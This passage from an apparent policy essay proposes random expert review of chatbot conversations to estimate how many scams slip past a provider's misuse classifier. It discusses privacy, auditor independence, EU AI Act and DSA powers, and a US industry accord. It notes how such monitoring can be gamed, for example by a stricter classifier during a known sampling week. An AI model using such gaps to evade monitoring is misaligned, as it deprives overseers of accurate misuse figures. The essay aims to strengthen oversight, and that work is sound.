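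A provider could avoid human reading altogether by having a model examine the sample and report only totals, but the estimate could be far too high. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the model would wrongly label about 20 of the 20,000 unflagged conversations as scams. Even if it also caught all eight real ones, the provider would estimate 140,000 missed scams instead of 40,000. The provider could correct most of this error by having experts read only the 28 conversations that the model picked out. This would spare almost 20,000 innocent people from having their conversations read, and for many providers it may be the only version of the programme that users would accept. But the estimate would include only scams that the model can recognise.

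Storing the sample for two years would let the provider re-examine it after discovering a new trick, but stored conversations can leak, and officials or litigants may demand them for reasons unrelated to measurement. Confidentiality laws help only while the people in charge respect them. In *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS*, Williamson and Chen (2026) argue that taxpayer privacy protections have eroded as the agency has become more politicised. A reasonable compromise is to keep the 22,000 sampled cases under tight access for a fixed period, then delete them, and to keep nothing else for the programme.

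The provider also has to decide what to do about conversations that users delete. Suppose users have deleted 5% of the unflagged sample, or 1,000 conversations, before the experts review it. If scams are ten times as common among the deleted conversations as among the rest, about four scams will be missing from the sample and 20,000 from the estimate. Drawing the sample within a day or so would reduce the problem. The provider should also publish how many sampled conversations it couldn't recover.

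### Who should draw, label and publish

A company that runs such a programme alone can choose a week likely to make it look good, interpret doubtful cases in its own favour or withhold a bad result. Government agencies can also withhold results. The IRS update due in autumn 2025 was to cover tax year 2023 and revise earlier years, and the agency still listed it as delayed in 2026. In April 2026 the IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, told a Senate committee that the agency was reviewing the "actual addressable tax gap". Johnson reports that he also questioned how useful the estimates were.

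Bisignano's question is reasonable, since some unpaid tax would cost more to collect than it is worth. Johnson accepts that a review may be warranted but argues that it shouldn't delay scheduled figures, and that the agency's statisticians need professional independence. This seems right. The IRS lost about a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and the missing update would have been a baseline for judging the effect on compliance. EconoTimes reports that the economist Paul Krugman has made a similar complaint. The public record doesn't show that anyone held the estimate back because of its findings, but outsiders can't rule that out when the people who control a number's release are also the people whose performance it reflects.

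The best evidence on how to organise outside checks comes from other industries. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on audits of factories, cars, company accounts and hospitals. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the factory did. Car owners who can choose their emissions tester tend to pick a lenient one. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Raji and colleagues conclude that if the audited company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and controls access, the audit may differ little from one the company does itself.

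None of these studies involved people classifying AI conversations, but the programme above has the same weakness. Its unflagged sample contained eight clear scams and 12 doubtful cases. A reviewer who wants to please the company can call all 12 innocent and report 40,000 missed scams, while one who wants to alarm the public can call them all scams and report 100,000. So who labels the cases may matter more than who draws the sample.

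An outside statistician can draw the sample without seeing any conversations. The provider sends her a list of reference numbers, each marked as flagged or unflagged. She picks 22,000, and the provider must produce them. She compares the list's length with separate records of the service's traffic to check that the provider hasn't dropped embarrassing accounts. The provider also shouldn't know in advance which week will be sampled, because it could run a stricter classifier that week. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods.

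Company staff could do most of the labelling, since they know the product and are already bound by its privacy rules. Outside experts would relabel every case the staff marked as misuse, every doubtful case and a random sample of the rest, without seeing the staff's labels. A levy on all providers could pay these experts. Replacing them every few years would stop them getting too close to the company. However, the evidence that rotation improves audits is mixed, and new experts need time to learn the scammers' methods.

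The outsiders also need to see the raw histories. Raji and colleagues describe an analysis which found that labour inspections by the accounting firm PwC missed major violations, partly because managers screened the information and interviews in advance. A summary written by the provider's own model could likewise cause reviewers to miss misuse, even if nobody intended it.

The results should be published on a date fixed in advance, whatever they are. The company could have a few weeks to object to the release of confidential details, but no power to cancel publication.

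### What the new EU and US rules cover

The EU has the stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. The Commission can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The most promising route to misuse figures is Article 91 of the Act, which lets the European Commission demand any information it needs to assess whether a provider is complying. A company that supplies incorrect or misleading information can be fined. The Commission could probably use this power to obtain an estimate that a provider has already made. It is much less clear whether the Commission could make a provider start a random review programme, because the article covers supplying information and doesn't mention producing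 new measurements.

*Article 92* lets the Commission evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has received isn't enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access the Commission may request, including the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, but the list doesn't include user conversations. The regulation also allows "all levels of access granted to employees". This phrase describes access to the model, though someone might try to extend it to conversation logs.

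These rules are better on independence. The Commission chooses the experts, and it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A misuse programme could copy that rule almost unchanged.

Providers can also comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code calls for providers to monitor their models after release and gives 11 examples of how. One is to collect information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and the incidents that follow. A provider could satisfy this with a list of cases it had caught. Under the code, providers also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This access helps evaluators learn what a criminal could do with the model, but not how many criminals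 are doing it.

A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to users. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), its search function is now subject to risk assessments, independent audits, data access requirements and transparency reporting. OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). An auditor could reasonably ask how OpenAI knows its safeguards work, and a random sample would be a good answer. But only some ChatGPT users use its search, and a fraudster polishing a letter doesn't need to search for anything.

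The American commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

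None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires a company to estimate misuse by its users. An ambitious auditor might ask for an estimate anyway, because the auditor's job is to judge whether the controls work, and nobody can say whether a misuse classifier works without knowing how much it misses. But a less ambitious auditor could sign off after confirming that the classifier is switched on, that staff answer its alerts and that the board receives a report.

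The accord does little to prevent the easier audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the criticism fits the evidence Raji and colleagues collected, since the companies are hiring their own auditors.

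### The case against measuring

If the ten fraud experts spent all 5,000 hours on flagged conversations instead, they could review 10,000 and confirm about 3,000 scams, compared with 608 under the random programme. The random programme therefore leaves about 2,400 more scam conversations unconfirmed each quarter, and some of those will have victims.

However, the eight unflagged scams are the programme's only examples of scams the classifier missed, and ordinary enforcement would never have produced them. If the experts learn enough from them to help the classifier catch a quarter of the scams it now misses, it will flag another 10,000 scam conversations every week. They may not learn that much from eight examples, particularly if all eight work differently.

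Checking for more categories of misuse would cost less than it might seem, because an expert who is already reading a history to look for scams can also look for harassment or malware. No realistic budget would make the programme work for the rarest kinds of misuse. Small companies would need almost as large a sample as big ones, and may not be able to afford even $2 million a year. Several of them could share a team of reviewers, or a regulator could exempt them and accept that misuse of their services would go unmeasured.

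False precision is a more serious worry. Suppose the classifier missed 40,000 scams, and the provider replaces most of its expert reading with a language model. The model examines 2 million unflagged conversations and catches 70% of the scams among them, and experts then remove its false alarms. The provider will estimate about 28,000 missed scams, with a 95% range of roughly 26,000 to 30,000. The experts' own range of 17,000 to 79,000 is much wider but contains the true number. A newspaper, a regulator or the company's own board would probably trust the narrower range.

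The provider can reduce this danger by publishing a range that accounts for sampling error, undecided cases and uncertainty about detection. GAO did something similar with tax fraud, publishing a wide range and listing the main assumptions behind each of its simulations. Readers may still quote only the top or bottom of the range, but that is a smaller mistake than treating the number of banned accounts, the figure they have now, as the amount of misuse.

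Publishing could also help violators. If the provider announces that its classifier catches 60% of scams, some scammers who believed it caught 90% will become bolder, while some who believed it caught 20% should be put off. Nobody knows whether scammers more often overestimate or underestimate the rate. A breakdown by technique would be much more dangerous than an overall figure, because it would show scammers which methods work. The provider could give the breakdown to its auditors and publish only totals, after a six-month delay. The delay must be the same every time, so that the provider can't use security as an excuse to postpone a bad result.

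Finally, a company that measures honestly may look worse than its competitors. If it announces 100,000 scam conversations a week while a rival announces how many accounts it has banned, customers may think the honest company has the bigger problem, so Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors have little reason to go first. They would have less to fear if they all published on the same day, using the same definition of a scam and the same sampling rules. A regulator could require this, or the companies could agree to it. The six that signed the American accord have already promised to meet regularly to set standards.
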